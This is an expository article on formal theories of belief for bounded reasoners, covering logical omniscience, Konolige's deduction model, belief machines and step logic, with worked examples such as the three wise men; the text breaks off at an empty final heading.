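# Modelling the beliefs of bounded reasoners as proof search

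## Belief, proof and limited reasoning

People and computer programs are bounded reasoners, meaning that they have limited time, memory or proof length. Since the 1980s, logicians, cognitive scientists and researchers on artificial agents have proposed theories in which a bounded reasoner's beliefs are what a limited search for proofs has found. These theories compete with an older account from philosophical logic, in which anyone who believes some sentences thereby believes everything that follows from them.

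### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system is a language together with axioms and inference rules. The language has an exact grammar, so a machine can check whether a string of symbols is a sentence. The axioms are sentences one may write down without deriving them, and the rules allow one to derive further sentences. A typical rule is modus ponens, which allows one to derive ψ from φ and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ"). A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If the list also uses premises that are not axioms, such as "it is raining", logicians tend to call it a derivation from those premises.

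Checking a proof is mechanical. The axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the whole numbers, fit on a page, and a program can check a proposed proof line by line without any understanding of numbers. Finding a proof is much harder. A program could go through all texts in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the given sentence. This search eventually succeeds if there is a proof, but never stops if there isn't. It can also take far too long, since an alphabet of fifty symbols yields about 10^170 texts of just a hundred symbols.

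### Logical omniscience

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the older account its lasting form in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Take all the ways the world could be. Some of these possible worlds fit what an agent takes to be the case, and the others do not. The agent believes a sentence when the sentence is true in every world that the agent considers possible. (Knowledge works the same way, except that the actual world must be among those worlds.)

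The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

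In a possible-worlds model, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Suppose it believes φ and φ → ψ. Both are true in all of those worlds, and since each world obeys the laws of logic, ψ is true in all of them too, so the agent also believes ψ. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) point out in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that the same argument covers any number of premises and any length of deduction. The agent is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every tautology, since tautologies are true in all worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Hintikka's book and describes solving it as a matter of balancing how far a system idealises its agents against how much logic those agents can really do.

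Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* that if people know every logical consequence of what they know, then someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems, including those no one has proved. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, gives a similar example with chess. Two computer agents are about to play, and one confirms that the other knows the rules. Chess is a finite game, so the rules settle whether White has a forced win. The agents conclude that they must both know the answer and have no reason to play, even though neither could search more than a tiny fraction of the game tree.

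In the chess case, a procedure exists that would give the answer, but it would take far too long to run. In the case of Peano arithmetic, no procedure correctly sorts every sentence into theorems and non-theorems, so a faster computer would not help. Even when a procedure exists, someone who has it may not know the answer. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the largest prime known that year, 2^43112609 − 1. One can easily write a program guaranteed to find the next prime, yet nobody would call that prime "known". He suggests this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first prime but no provably efficient method for finding the second.

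Real people fail at far easier problems. Parikh cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's puzzle of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) and 56% of a group at the University of Michigan (164 of 293) got the price of the ball wrong. A few seconds of checking rules out the intuitive answer of ten cents, so the limit here was presumably effort rather than capacity. Parikh also notes that people benefit from not believing every consequence of their beliefs. Most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other, and classical logic lets one derive anything from a contradiction, so if they believed all the consequences, they would believe every statement.

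Hintikka knew about the difficulty from the start. He first replied that his logic describes which positions a person can defend. On this account, if an argument you would accept leads from what you know to ψ, you cannot reasonably keep denying that you know ψ. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, finds this circular, as earlier critics had. Some sentences are too long for anyone to read, so no actual person would accept an argument that contains them. Counting every proof as an acceptable argument repairs the definition, but then "defensible" just means what the logic already proves.

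Hintikka had changed his approach by *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted in 1989), where he called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and let agents consider worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. How well hidden the contradiction must be depends on how many nested uses of "every" and "some" the agent must unpack in the sentence. This is already a kind of resource bound, but it depends on the sentence and is the same for every reader.

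### Belief as what a search finds

Other repairs put the bound on the reasoner. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four of them. The closest to proof search is algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows φ if her algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about φ. The theories of proof search rest on the case where the algorithm looks for derivations. In these theories, believing a sentence means having found a derivation of it, or being able to find one within a budget.

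A theory of belief must either count only what a reasoner has derived or also count what it could derive. Few people have ever considered whether 1,004 is even, but it would be odd to say that they don't believe it. That is some reason to count what a reasoner could readily derive. But "could derive" needs a limit, because with an unlimited budget and a full set of rules the reasoner is omniscient again. Klassen and colleagues therefore divide beliefs into levels. A sentence is at level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k effort, where effort is the depth to which the agent must split into cases ("suppose a is true; now suppose it is false"). Take the premises "a or b" and "if a or b, then c". In their logic c is missing from level 0 and appears at level 1, after a split on a. This is slightly strange, because the inference is modus ponens, which is about as easy as inference gets.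 Any measure of effort will have some quirks like this, and so will any theory that defines belief by effort.

Parikh has a more basic objection to explaining ignorance by difficulty. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true. If it is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. If it is false, a single even number refutes it. Either way there is a short route to the answer, so it is unclear what it means to call the question too hard. The natural response is to fix the system first, and measure difficulty by how far a sentence is from the reasoner's own axioms under the reasoner's own rules. I think this meets the objection, but it means that how hard a sentence is to believe always depends on the reasoner's system.

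A theory built on this idea has to specify which rules the reasoner has, in what order it searches, and what it should believe before the search ends. A reasoner may lack some rule of ordinary logic, and then it cannot reach certain consequences however long it runs. In Kurt Konolige's deduction model of the 1980s, these missing rules are what limit belief. Order matters when effort is limited, because two reasoners with the same rules can put the same effort into different parts of the search. Interim beliefs matter because most searches on hard questions are unfinished when somebody needs an answer.

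### The base example

A toy case makes the effect of search order easy to count. A reasoner has two facts, p and q, and these rules:

- p → r
- q → s
- (r and s) → g
- p → t1, p → t2, and so on up to p → t40

The question is whether g is true. For example, p could stand for "it is raining" and the t's for forty consequences of rain that are not part of the question.

Forward search applies rules to what the reasoner has already derived, regardless of the question. On the first pass through the rules, it adds r, s and all forty t's. On the second pass, it uses r and s to derive g. It adds 43 new sentences in total, but only r, s and g are relevant to the question.

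Backward search starts from the sentence in question and replaces it with subgoals that would prove it. Only one rule ends in g, so the reasoner needs r and s. Only one rule ends in r, and it requires p, which is a fact. Likewise, s requires q, another fact. The search visits five goals (g, r, s, p, q) and never visits a t.

If the forward search is limited to, say, twenty new sentences, a reasoner that takes the t rules first derives twenty t's and no g. A reasoner that starts with the other three rules reaches g in three steps. If belief is what the search has found, the first reasoner doesn't believe g and the second does, although they have the same facts, rules and limit.

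Forward search does better with some sets of rules. Suppose the forty t rules are replaced by u1 → g, u2 → g, and so on up to u40 → g, where none of the u's is provable. Forward search never derives a u, so it never applies the new rules and adds only r, s and g. Backward search from g has 41 rules that conclude g, and only one of them leads to a proof. In the worst case it tries forty dead ends before it reaches r and s, and visits 45 goals in all. If it picks rules in random order, it tries twenty dead ends on average.

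Forward search takes many steps when the facts have many consequences, and backward search does when the goal has many possible reasons. The toy case also understates the work of backward search, because each u fails at once. In a realistic problem, each u might have several rules, and the reasoner would have to exhaust a whole tree of subgoals before giving up on it. If the rule g → u1 were added, a backward search that doesn't check for repeated goals could loop between g and u1 forever.

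### Before the search ends

A reasoner can have evidence for a mathematical sentence without a complete proof. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for an enormous range of even numbers without finding an exception, and larger even numbers tend to have more ways of splitting into two primes, which makes an exception further out less likely. Each of these is a partial argument, one that bears on a sentence without proving or refuting it. Aggregation means combining several partial arguments into one estimate or one credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ordinary probability theory is little help in setting credences on mathematics, because its axioms give every logical truth probability 1 and so require logical omniscience. A reasoner can't pick the numbers freely either. Parikh describes a Carol who gives X and Y a probability of 0.3 each and "X or Y" a probability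 of 0.8. An opponent who bets $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y" at her odds makes money whatever happens. To avoid such losses, Carol has to work out how the sentences are logically related, which takes deduction. Logical inductors, the subject of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), assign credences to unproved sentences while that deduction is still going on.

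### What a reasoner believes about itself

A reasoner that knows its search is limited may also have beliefs about its own beliefs. Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Positive introspection is the principle that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it (Bφ → BBφ). Negative introspection is the principle that if the agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't (¬Bφ → B¬Bφ). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka accepted the positive principle for knowledge and rejected the negative one, while Timothy Williamson has argued against the positive principle for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation.

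For a reasoner that searches for proofs, the two introspection principles can take different amounts of work. If believing a sentence means having it on a list of sentences already derived, both are easy, since the reasoner can look at the list. Suppose instead that believing a sentence means being able to derive it within a budget. A successful search then produces a derivation the reasoner can check, but without a derivation, the reasoner must use up the budget or run out of things to try before it learns that it doesn't believe the sentence. In the second version of the base example, a backward reasoner without the rule (r and s) → g would have to work through all forty u's to learn that it doesn't believe g. If the search has no limit and the system is as strong as Peano arithmetic, there is no general method for finding out that a sentence has no proof.

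Even positive introspection can fail when a proof is close to the reasoner's length limit. Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ" and □_k φ for "there is a proof of φ of at most k symbols". The obvious way to prove □_k φ is to exhibit the short proof and verify it inside the system, but that verification is itself a proof and may well be longer than k symbols.

Self-trust is a reasoner's expectation that what it will later prove or believe is correct. In the simplest case, the reasoner accepts □φ → φ, meaning that if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true. A reasoner can trust itself completely and still be wrong, or be right about everything without having an opinion on whether it is right.

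In possible-worlds models, self-trust can follow without a separate assumption. Negative introspection holds in such a model when any two worlds reachable from a given world are also reachable from each other. The two may be the same world, so every world the agent considers possible is reachable from itself. If Bφ is true in one of those worlds, φ is therefore true there as well, and the agent believes Bφ → φ for every φ. By contrast, a reasoner whose beliefs are derivations accepts □φ → φ only if that sentence is among its axioms or it can find a proof of it.

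## Konolige's deduction model: belief as what incomplete rules derive

Kurt Konolige developed the deduction model at SRI, first in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and then in his Stanford thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). He had computer agents in mind, such as a program that makes plans or holds conversations and so must represent what other agents believe. Such a program might store its own beliefs as sentences and use some procedure to draw conclusions from them. Konolige based his definition of belief on this design.

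### The deduction structure

A deduction structure consists of a base set of sentences the agent starts from, such as facts it has learned, and a set of inference rules. Each rule must take a fixed, finite number of premises, and a program must be able to compute the conclusion from them. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, suggest that Konolige fixed the number of premises to exclude default rules. For example, the default rule "conclude that a bird can fly unless you believe something to the contrary" depends on everything the agent believes.

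The agent's belief subsystem holds the base set and the rules. When some other part of the agent, say the planner, queries a sentence φ, the subsystem tries to prove φ from the base set. With Δ for the base set and ρ for the rules, the agent's beliefs are

close(Δ, ρ) = {φ : Δ ⊢_ρ φ},

where Δ ⊢_ρ φ means that there is a derivation of φ from Δ that uses only rules in ρ. This set is closed under the rules: if the agent believes the premises of one of its rules, it also believes the conclusion, which can then serve as a premise for the next step. The agent still need not be logically omniscient, because ρ may lack some of the rules of ordinary logic.

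In the base example, let the base set be p and q, and let each arrow be an inference rule. The closure then has 45 sentences: p, q, r, s, g and the forty t's. If we remove the rule that leads from r and s to g, 44 remain. The agent believes r and believes s but doesn't believe g, and further search won't change that. The forward reasoner that used up its limit on the t's also lacked g, but a high enough limit would have let it derive g. Search order has no effect in Konolige's model because the closure contains everything that any order would eventually reach.

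One can also put the arrows into the base set as sentences and let ρ contain general rules of logic. To get from p and q to g, the agent then needs modus ponens and the rule that combines r and s into "r and s". Without the combining rule, it believes r, s, and (r and s) → g, but not g, a combination that is impossible for a possible-worlds agent.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent may also have to answer questions about what someone else believes. If the query is "does Sue believe r?", the subsystem passes r to a model of Sue's subsystem, which contains the sentences and rules that the agent attributes to her. If the agent attributes to her both p and the rule from p to r, the answer is yes. It can attribute weaker rules to Sue than its own. The chess robots in *Belief and Incompleteness* made the mistake of assuming that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs.

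Introspection works in a similar way, except that the agent queries its own subsystem. To answer "do I believe φ?", the agent submits φ as a new query. If the answer is yes, the agent also believes Bφ, which gives it positive introspection. In *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, Konolige (1985) wanted a theory that describes introspection and that engineers could also use to build it into robots.

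Negative introspection is harder to model. The agent would have to conclude ¬Bφ from the fact that φ is missing from its beliefs, but a rule in a deduction structure can only start from sentences that are present. Kaplan and Schubert therefore object to Konolige's use of the negative introspection axiom, since it describes an agent that can't exist in his own logic. The machines in his account of introspection can query themselves, which takes them outside the deduction model proper.

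Around the same time, Konolige's colleague Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic, which models agents with full knowledge of their own beliefs. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) starts from the old puzzle of why "P is true, but I don't believe P" is very odd to say, while "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is ordinary. In Moore's logic, "I believe P" is true exactly when P is in the agent's set of beliefs. An agent that learns P must then give up its belief that it doesn't believe P, so new information can remove old beliefs. The logic describes ideally rational agents, and in its original form it was hard to prove that any belief set meets all its conditions.

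A self-query can set off further self-queries. Suppose the agent's base set contains Bg → g ("if I believe g, then g is true"), and a backward search is trying to prove g. The search sets the subgoal Bg, which leads to a self-query about g, which sets the subgoal Bg again, and so on forever. A bound on the depth of self-queries stops this, and the agent answers that it doesn't believe g, which seems right if nothing else supports g.

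A bound also has drawbacks. Suppose the agent believes p and may nest at most two self-queries. The query BBp takes two (first Bp, then p), so the answer is yes. The query BBBp would take three, so the answer is no. The agent therefore believes BBp but not BBBp, and positive introspection fails at the bound. If the agent also treats a failed self-query as proof that it lacks a belief, it ends up with a false belief about itself. To answer ¬BBBp ("I don't believe BBp"), it poses BBp as a self-query, runs out of depth before reaching p, and wrongly concludes that it doesn't believe BBp. To avoid this mistake, the subsystem would need separate answers for "I found no proof" and "I ran out of depth".

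Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, apply a similar bound to possible-worlds agents. Each agent has a depth, and it can know a sentence only if the sentence has no more nested "knows" than that depth. Within this limit, the agent is still omniscient. Knowing that one knows φ takes one more level than knowing φ, so an agent can introspect on φ only if it has a level to spare. Even then, because an agent in this logic may not know its own depth, the positive introspection axiom gives it only "if I am deep enough for φ, then I know φ", which is slightly weaker than "I know φ".

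This ignorance matters in the muddy children puzzle. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. An adult announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. With two muddy children, Ann sees that Ben is muddy and reasons that if she were clean, Ben would have known in the first round. Ben did not answer then, so Ann must be muddy. Ann has to reason about what Ben knows, which takes depth 1. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and know that it does, so a child with enough depth can still fail because it doesn't know how deep it can reason.

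### Whether closure is still too strong

Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, objects that even incomplete rules generally give an agent too many beliefs. In the chess case, a robot needs some rule like "if I have a move after which every reply loses for my opponent, then I can win from here" to solve a three-move endgame. But closure lets it apply the rule to its own conclusions without limit, so it also believes the right answer about the opening position. If we take the rule away, the robot can't solve the short endgame either. The two problems differ in the amount of work they require, which a set of rules under closure can't directly express.

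Konolige hinted at a way to count steps inside the language. For an agent that can apply modus ponens at most n times, he tags each sentence with a depth D and uses the rule

from D(k) ∧ φ and D(l) ∧ (φ → ψ), derive D(k + l + 1) ∧ ψ, provided k + l + 1 ≤ n.

Suppose n is 2 and the base set contains a0, a0 → a1, a1 → a2 and a2 → a3, all with depth 0. The agent derives a1 at depth 1 and a2 at depth 2. It can't derive a3, because a3 would have depth 3. The beliefs are still technically closed under a rule, and the agent is limited as intended.

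Kaplan and Schubert reject this device. On any ordinary reading of D the rule isn't sound, so D has to mean something special inside the agent's beliefs, and then it is unclear what we attribute to the agent when we report those beliefs. The language also allows sentences such as D(5) on its own, which mean nothing in the scheme. A stricter grammar could probably fix the second problem. The first is more serious, at least for anyone who wants to express their own beliefs and the agent's in the same language.

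Wooldridge's own proposal starts from the set of belief states that the agent could be in, without modelling how it reasons. If every such state that contains the sentences in Δ also contains φ, then an observer who knows that the agent believes Δ can safely predict that it believes φ. The pairs (Δ, φ) for which this holds make up the agent's belief extension relation. Wooldridge proves that every deduction structure has an equivalent in this framework, which also allows for agents whose reasoning isn't logical inference.

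However, an observer can safely predict few of the beliefs of an agent that counts steps. The agent with n = 2 believes a2 and a2 → a3 but not a3, so an observer can't predict a3 from the first two beliefs alone. Even the easiest uses of modus ponens can't be safely predicted, since the agent may always have used its last step to reach one of the premises. To predict more, the observer would have to know how the agent reached its beliefs.

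### Sentences and premises

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, who helped develop the effort levels described earlier, had a different objection to treating belief as a list of sentences. In a 1984 paper on implicit and explicit belief, he argued that such lists are too fine-grained. An agent could have "p or q" on its list without "q or p", although the two seem to be the same belief. In his own logic, beliefs depend on situations, which are like possible worlds except that a sentence may be both true and false in one of them. Any situation that makes "p or q" true also makes "q or p" true, so the agent believes both or neither.

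Konolige can reply that we can give the agent a rule that swaps the two halves of an "or", since the deduction model permits very fine distinctions but doesn't require them. This answers the particular example, although someone still has to write a rule for each pair of sentences that ought to count as the same belief. Levesque's approach has the opposite weakness, because it loses some inferences that everyone makes. If p is both true and false in a situation, then p and "not p or q" can both be true there while q isn't, so his agent can believe the first two sentences without believing q. Kaplan and Schubert point out that anyone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but that many logics of explicit belief can't predict this. They see no reason to expect conditions on the meanings of sentences to pick out the inferences people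 find easy, since which inferences are easy depends on the mechanism people use.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a problem for any theory that identifies reasoning with proof, most fully in *Change in View* (1986). Logic describes what follows from what, but it doesn't determine what anyone should infer. Someone who believes φ and φ → ψ may notice that ψ is absurd and may sensibly give up φ or φ → ψ. Harman also thought that people have good reason not to fill their minds with trivial consequences, like the forty t's of the base example.

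The deduction model has no way to represent an agent dropping a premise. Kaplan and Schubert point out that an agent in the model can learn something only by adding a sentence to its base set. An agent that believes φ and then learns ¬φ therefore believes both. This is a limitation even though the model describes only what an agent believes given its base set, not what it ought to believe, because agents do in fact drop premises.

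### Belief machines and simulation

Kaplan and Schubert replace the rules with an arbitrary computation, which they call a belief machine. It has two functions, TELL and ASK. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence, and returns the next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence, and returns yes or no in finite time. The agent believes φ if ASK returns yes for φ. The machine may store information internally as sentences, maps, graphs or anything else.

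The machine is meant to cover only what an agent can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people would say they have always known whether twelve is prime, but they have to think about 97, and afterwards they say they worked it out. In the model, this thinking happens outside the machine, and the agent then enters the result with TELL. This answers part of Wooldridge's objection, since closure applies only to the easy inferences.

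TELL also gives the model a way to drop premises. One of the paper's example machines stores sentences in the order it learned them. Suppose it learns p, then q, and then "not both p and q". It accepts the new sentence and discards p, the older of the two sentences that together conflict with it. The model can therefore describe an agent that changes its mind, though it doesn't answer Harman's question of which premise a rational agent would give up.

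The main result concerns simulation. If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, an observer may conclude that she expects rain, because the observer would expect rain in her place. More exactly, the observer enters some of Mary's beliefs into a fresh copy of the machine, asks it about ψ, and attributes ψ to Mary if the answer is yes. The risk is that Mary also believes other things, which might have kept her from concluding ψ. Assuming that everyone has the same machine, Kaplan and Schubert prove that simulation never gives a wrong answer if the machine meets three constraints:

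- Closure: entering a sentence that the machine already believes doesn't change its beliefs.
- Finite basis: the machine can reach any of its possible sets of beliefs from its initial state through a finite list of sentences, accepting each one without giving up an earlier belief.
- Commutativity: it accepts such a list in any order, with the same beliefs at the end.

The proof starts from finite basis, which gives us a list of sentences that produces all of Mary's beliefs. Closure lets us add the beliefs that the observer used to the end of the list without changing what it produces, and commutativity lets us move them to the front. The machine then believes ψ as soon as it has processed them, just as in the simulation, and it gives up no beliefs while it processes the rest. So Mary believes ψ.

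The agent that can apply modus ponens only twice violates closure. It believes a2 but not a3, yet it would derive a3 if a2 were entered as a new fact. An observer who simulates it from a2 and a2 → a3 will therefore wrongly attribute a3 to it. Machines that draw default conclusions and later withdraw them can't satisfy both finite basis and commutativity.

Negative introspection can also lead an observer to attribute the wrong beliefs. Suppose the observer knows only that Mary believes p. A simulated machine that has been given only p doesn't believe q, so by negative introspection it believes "I don't believe q". The observer attributes this belief to Mary, but she may have learned q separately. An agent's knowledge of what it doesn't believe depends on everything it believes, so an observer who knows only some of its beliefs can't work it out.

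Kaplan and Schubert also show that the two models differ in power, by constructing a belief machine that meets their constraints but matches no finite set of Konolige's rules. Certain sentences each correspond to a program. When the machine receives one, it acquires infinitely many further beliefs if the program eventually stops, and none if the program runs forever. If a finite set of rules matched this machine, one could detect when a closure is finite and so list all the programs that never stop, which is impossible. The difference disappears if infinitely many rules are allowed and the machine never rejects a sentence. For describing real programs, it probably matters more that most of them have a control mechanism that determines which rule to apply and when to stop applying rules. An equivalent deduction structure, if there is one, has to build all of that into its rules.

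### Ascribing beliefs to a bounded agent

Simulation is harder when the agents differ in how they search. In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and two co-authors modelled several bounded reasoners that reason about each other's beliefs, and noticed that such reasoners can ascribe beliefs incorrectly. Alechina and Logan (2010) then showed in *Belief ascription under bounded resources* that agents with bounded computational resources and memory are not guaranteed to ascribe beliefs to each other correctly, even in the limit as they get more time to reason and observe.

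A small variation on the base example makes this plausible. Suppose an agent has room for three sentences and starts with p and q. It can derive r, write s over q, and then write g over p, which leaves it with r, s and g. Or it can keep p and q and use the third place to cycle through all forty t's in order, in which case it never believes g. An observer who knows only the facts, the rules and the size of the memory can't tell whether the agent will come to believe g.

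Alechina and Logan solve this by ascribing a reasoning strategy to the other agent, in the form of preferences among sentences. If a bounded agent knows the other's strategy, its ascriptions are correct in the limit, though they may be wrong before that.

This result about other agents suggests that an agent may also have trouble predicting its own beliefs. It can find out what it believes now by querying itself, without a theory of its own strategy, but predicting what it will believe later is more like ascribing beliefs to someone else. An agent can follow a search strategy without having any sentence that describes it, so it may lack the information that Alechina and Logan's solution requires. Even if it has that information, a simulation takes up memory, and an agent with three places in memory can't simulate all three and also keep its own beliefs. Its beliefs may also change while the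 simulation runs, which the deduction model can't represent because it has no time steps.

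## Step logic: belief that grows while the agent reasons

In the deduction model, an agent already believes everything it could eventually derive, so the model is a poor fit for an agent with a deadline. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, use the example of Dudley, who has to save Nell from an oncoming train. Every second he spends planning leaves one second less for the rescue. He can act only on what he has concluded so far, and he has to keep track of the time.

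Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin (then publishing as Drapkin) and Donald Perlis, at the University of Maryland, proposed a logic for such agents in *Step-Logics* (1986). The agent has a finite set of beliefs at step 1, another at step 2, and so on for as long as it runs, with no final set. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare the older approach to letting theorems drop one by one into a tray, then studying the full tray without regard to when each theorem arrived.

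### What happens in one step

A step logic consists of a language and two functions. The observation function OBS gives the finite set of sentences that the agent takes in from outside at each step. The inference function INF takes the agent's history and returns its next finite set of beliefs. With Thm_i for the beliefs at step i, the definition is

Thm_0 = ∅, and Thm_i = INF(⟨Thm_0, OBS(1)⟩, …, ⟨Thm_{i−1}, OBS(i)⟩).

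The authors worked out one version in most detail, which they call SL7. Write B_i φ for "the agent believes φ at step i". The rules of SL7 are:

- Clock: at step i + 1, the agent derives Now(i + 1), "it is now step i + 1".
- Observation: it believes whatever it observes at that step.
- Modus ponens: if it believes φ and φ → ψ at step i, it derives ψ at step i + 1. A second form of the rule takes several premises at once.
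- Negative introspection: if φ occurs inside one of its beliefs at step i but is not itself a belief, it derives ¬B_i φ at step i + 1.
- Contradiction: if it believes both φ and ¬φ at step i, it records this fact at step i + 1.
- Inheritance: it keeps its other beliefs from one step to the next, except for Now(i) and any two sentences that it has just recorded as contradictory.

At each step, the agent applies every rule once wherever it can, so it cannot use a new conclusion as a premise until the next step.

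The clock makes some conclusions depend on when the agent draws them. *Active Logics*, by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, gives a robot the belief "if it is now noon, eat lunch". If the robot wakes at eight and takes one step per second, it cannot use this belief until step 14,400. If the robot stops halfway through a task to check its progress, the check also takes time. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* argues that the same reasoning process must account for this time, because a separate supervising process would also take time.

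### What the agent knows about its earlier steps

Suppose the agent has the facts and rules of the base example by step 0. At step 1 it derives r, s and all forty t's, and at step 2 it derives g from r and s. Because g occurs inside the rule (r and s) → g, the agent has been "aware" of g, in step logic's sense of the word, from the start. At step 2 it therefore also derives, by introspection, ¬B_1 g, which means that it did not believe g at step 1.

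So at step 2 the agent believes g and also believes that it did not believe g at step 1. Both beliefs are true, and the second stays true however much the agent learns, so the agent can safely inherit it at later steps. Without the index, the agent would have derived "I don't believe g" in the same step that it came to believe g.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis made self-knowledge lag by one step so that the agent always describes a finished list of beliefs. If the agent instead looked through its beliefs at step 1, found no g, and added "I don't believe g" to the same list, it would change the list it had just described. Before the addition, it also lacked the belief "I don't believe g". If it had recorded that too, the addition would have made the record false.

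The lag also makes negative introspection easy to compute. To find out whether it believed g at step 1, the agent looks for g in a finite list. If it identified belief with provability, it would have to show that g has no proof of any length, and there is often no general method for that. In *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, Drapkin and Perlis made this contrast precise for a simple agent that derives only tautologies. They showed that for every sentence φ and every step i, their theory of the agent proves either that the agent has derived φ by step i or that it hasn't, a property they call analytic completeness.

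Unlike Konolige's rules, INF can express negative introspection, because it takes the whole list as input and its output can depend on what is missing from the list. But the look-up shows only that the agent has not derived g yet, which is weaker than a proof that g is unprovable. At step 1 of the base example, the agent is one step from deriving g.

### The three wise men

If someone has had enough time to derive something and has not done so, that can be informative. In the three-wise-men puzzle, a king seats his three advisors in a column, all facing forward, and puts a card behind each of them. Every card is black or white, and the king tells them that at least one is white. The man at the back sees the two cards in front of him, the man in the middle sees one, and the man in front sees none. Each must announce the colour of his card as soon as he knows it. After several minutes of silence,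 the man in front says that his card is white.

The wise men have no one to divide their reasoning into rounds, as the adult's repeated questions did for the muddy children. They have only silence to go on, so they have to judge how long the others would have needed. Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, objects that earlier formal treatments ignored the need for this judgement.

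Her solution models the man in front. He starts at step 1 with sixteen axioms about what the others can see and how they reason. If both cards in front of the man at the back were black, that man would know this at step 1, work out at step 2 that his own card is white, and announce it at step 3. The derivation then runs as follows:

| Step | What the man in front concludes |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | The man at the back made no announcement at step 3. |
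| 7 | The man in the middle knew this at step 4. |
| 8 | At step 5, the man in the middle knew that the man at the back had not known his own colour at step 2. |
| 9 | At step 6, he knew that the man at the back had not seen two black cards. |
| 10–11 | By step 8, he knew that if the front card is black, his own is white. |
| 12–13 | He would have announced this by step 10 if he had seen a black card, and he made no announcement. |
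| 14–15 | So he did not know at step 8 that the front card is black. |
| 16–17 | He can see the front card, so it isn't black. It is white. |

The two uses of negative introspection come at steps 5 and 12. At step 5, the man in front notes that at step 4 he knew of no announcement made at step 3, because it takes him one step to hear an announcement and another to notice that he hasn't heard one.

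The derivation works only if everyone thinks at the same speed. Suppose the front card is black, the middle one is white, and the man in the middle is one step slow. He would speak at step 11, but the man in front would already have taken the silence at step 10 as evidence and would wrongly conclude that his own card is white. Alechina and Logan's agents needed to know each other's strategies to ascribe beliefs correctly, and here the sixteen axioms supply that knowledge. Elgot-Drapkin and her co-authors concede in *Active Logics* that one axiom gives the man in the middle "perhaps too much" information, since he should be able to derive some of it himself.

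### Finding and dropping contradictions

An agent that draws conclusions from what it doesn't yet believe will sometimes be wrong. Robert Moore's brother problem is a simple case. Someone reasons that if he had a brother he would know it, that he knows of none, and that he therefore has none. In SL7, the first of these thoughts becomes the rule

Now(x) and ¬B_{x−1} b → ¬b,

where b stands for "I have a brother". If the agent has no other information about b, it derives ¬B_0 b at step 1 and ¬b at step 2, as it should.

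Now suppose that at step 0 it also believes m ("my parents have two sons") and m → b. At step 1 it derives b by modus ponens, but it also derives ¬B_0 b, since b was not yet on its list at step 0. At step 2 the brother rule gives it ¬b, so it believes both b and ¬b. It records the contradiction at step 3, and at step 4 it inherits neither b nor ¬b. It still believes m and m → b, so it derives b again. It can't derive ¬b again, because that would require ¬B_2 b, and it believed b at step 2. Its beliefs are therefore consistent from step 4 on.

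In a classical model with one final set of beliefs, the contradiction at step 2 would have made the agent believe every sentence. A step-logic agent draws only finitely many conclusions per step, so it has time to react to the contradiction. Unlike the deduction model's agent, it can also give up something it was told, because SL7 drops both conflicting sentences unless other beliefs support one of them. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues leave the choice of which sentence to restore to each application.

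The brother problem resolves itself partly by luck. If the agent had independent premises for b and for ¬b, it would derive both again after dropping them, and the contradiction would return at every step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that the agent would then have to examine the premises themselves. They also found that the wording of a rule matters. Take the brother rule in the form

Now(x) → (¬B_{x−1} b → ¬b),

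which is logically equivalent to the first version. At step 2 the agent detaches the second half and gets ¬B_0 b → ¬b. This sentence no longer mentions the current time, so the agent inherits it, along with ¬B_0 b, and derives ¬b at every step from then on. This is a rather worrying kind of failure, because someone writing rules for the agent could easily pick the wrong version.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis conjectured that there is a powerful and natural class of step logics that always regain consistency after finitely many contradictory observations. *Active Logics* later reported a recovery theorem for agents that receive no new observations after some step.

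### The growth of the belief set

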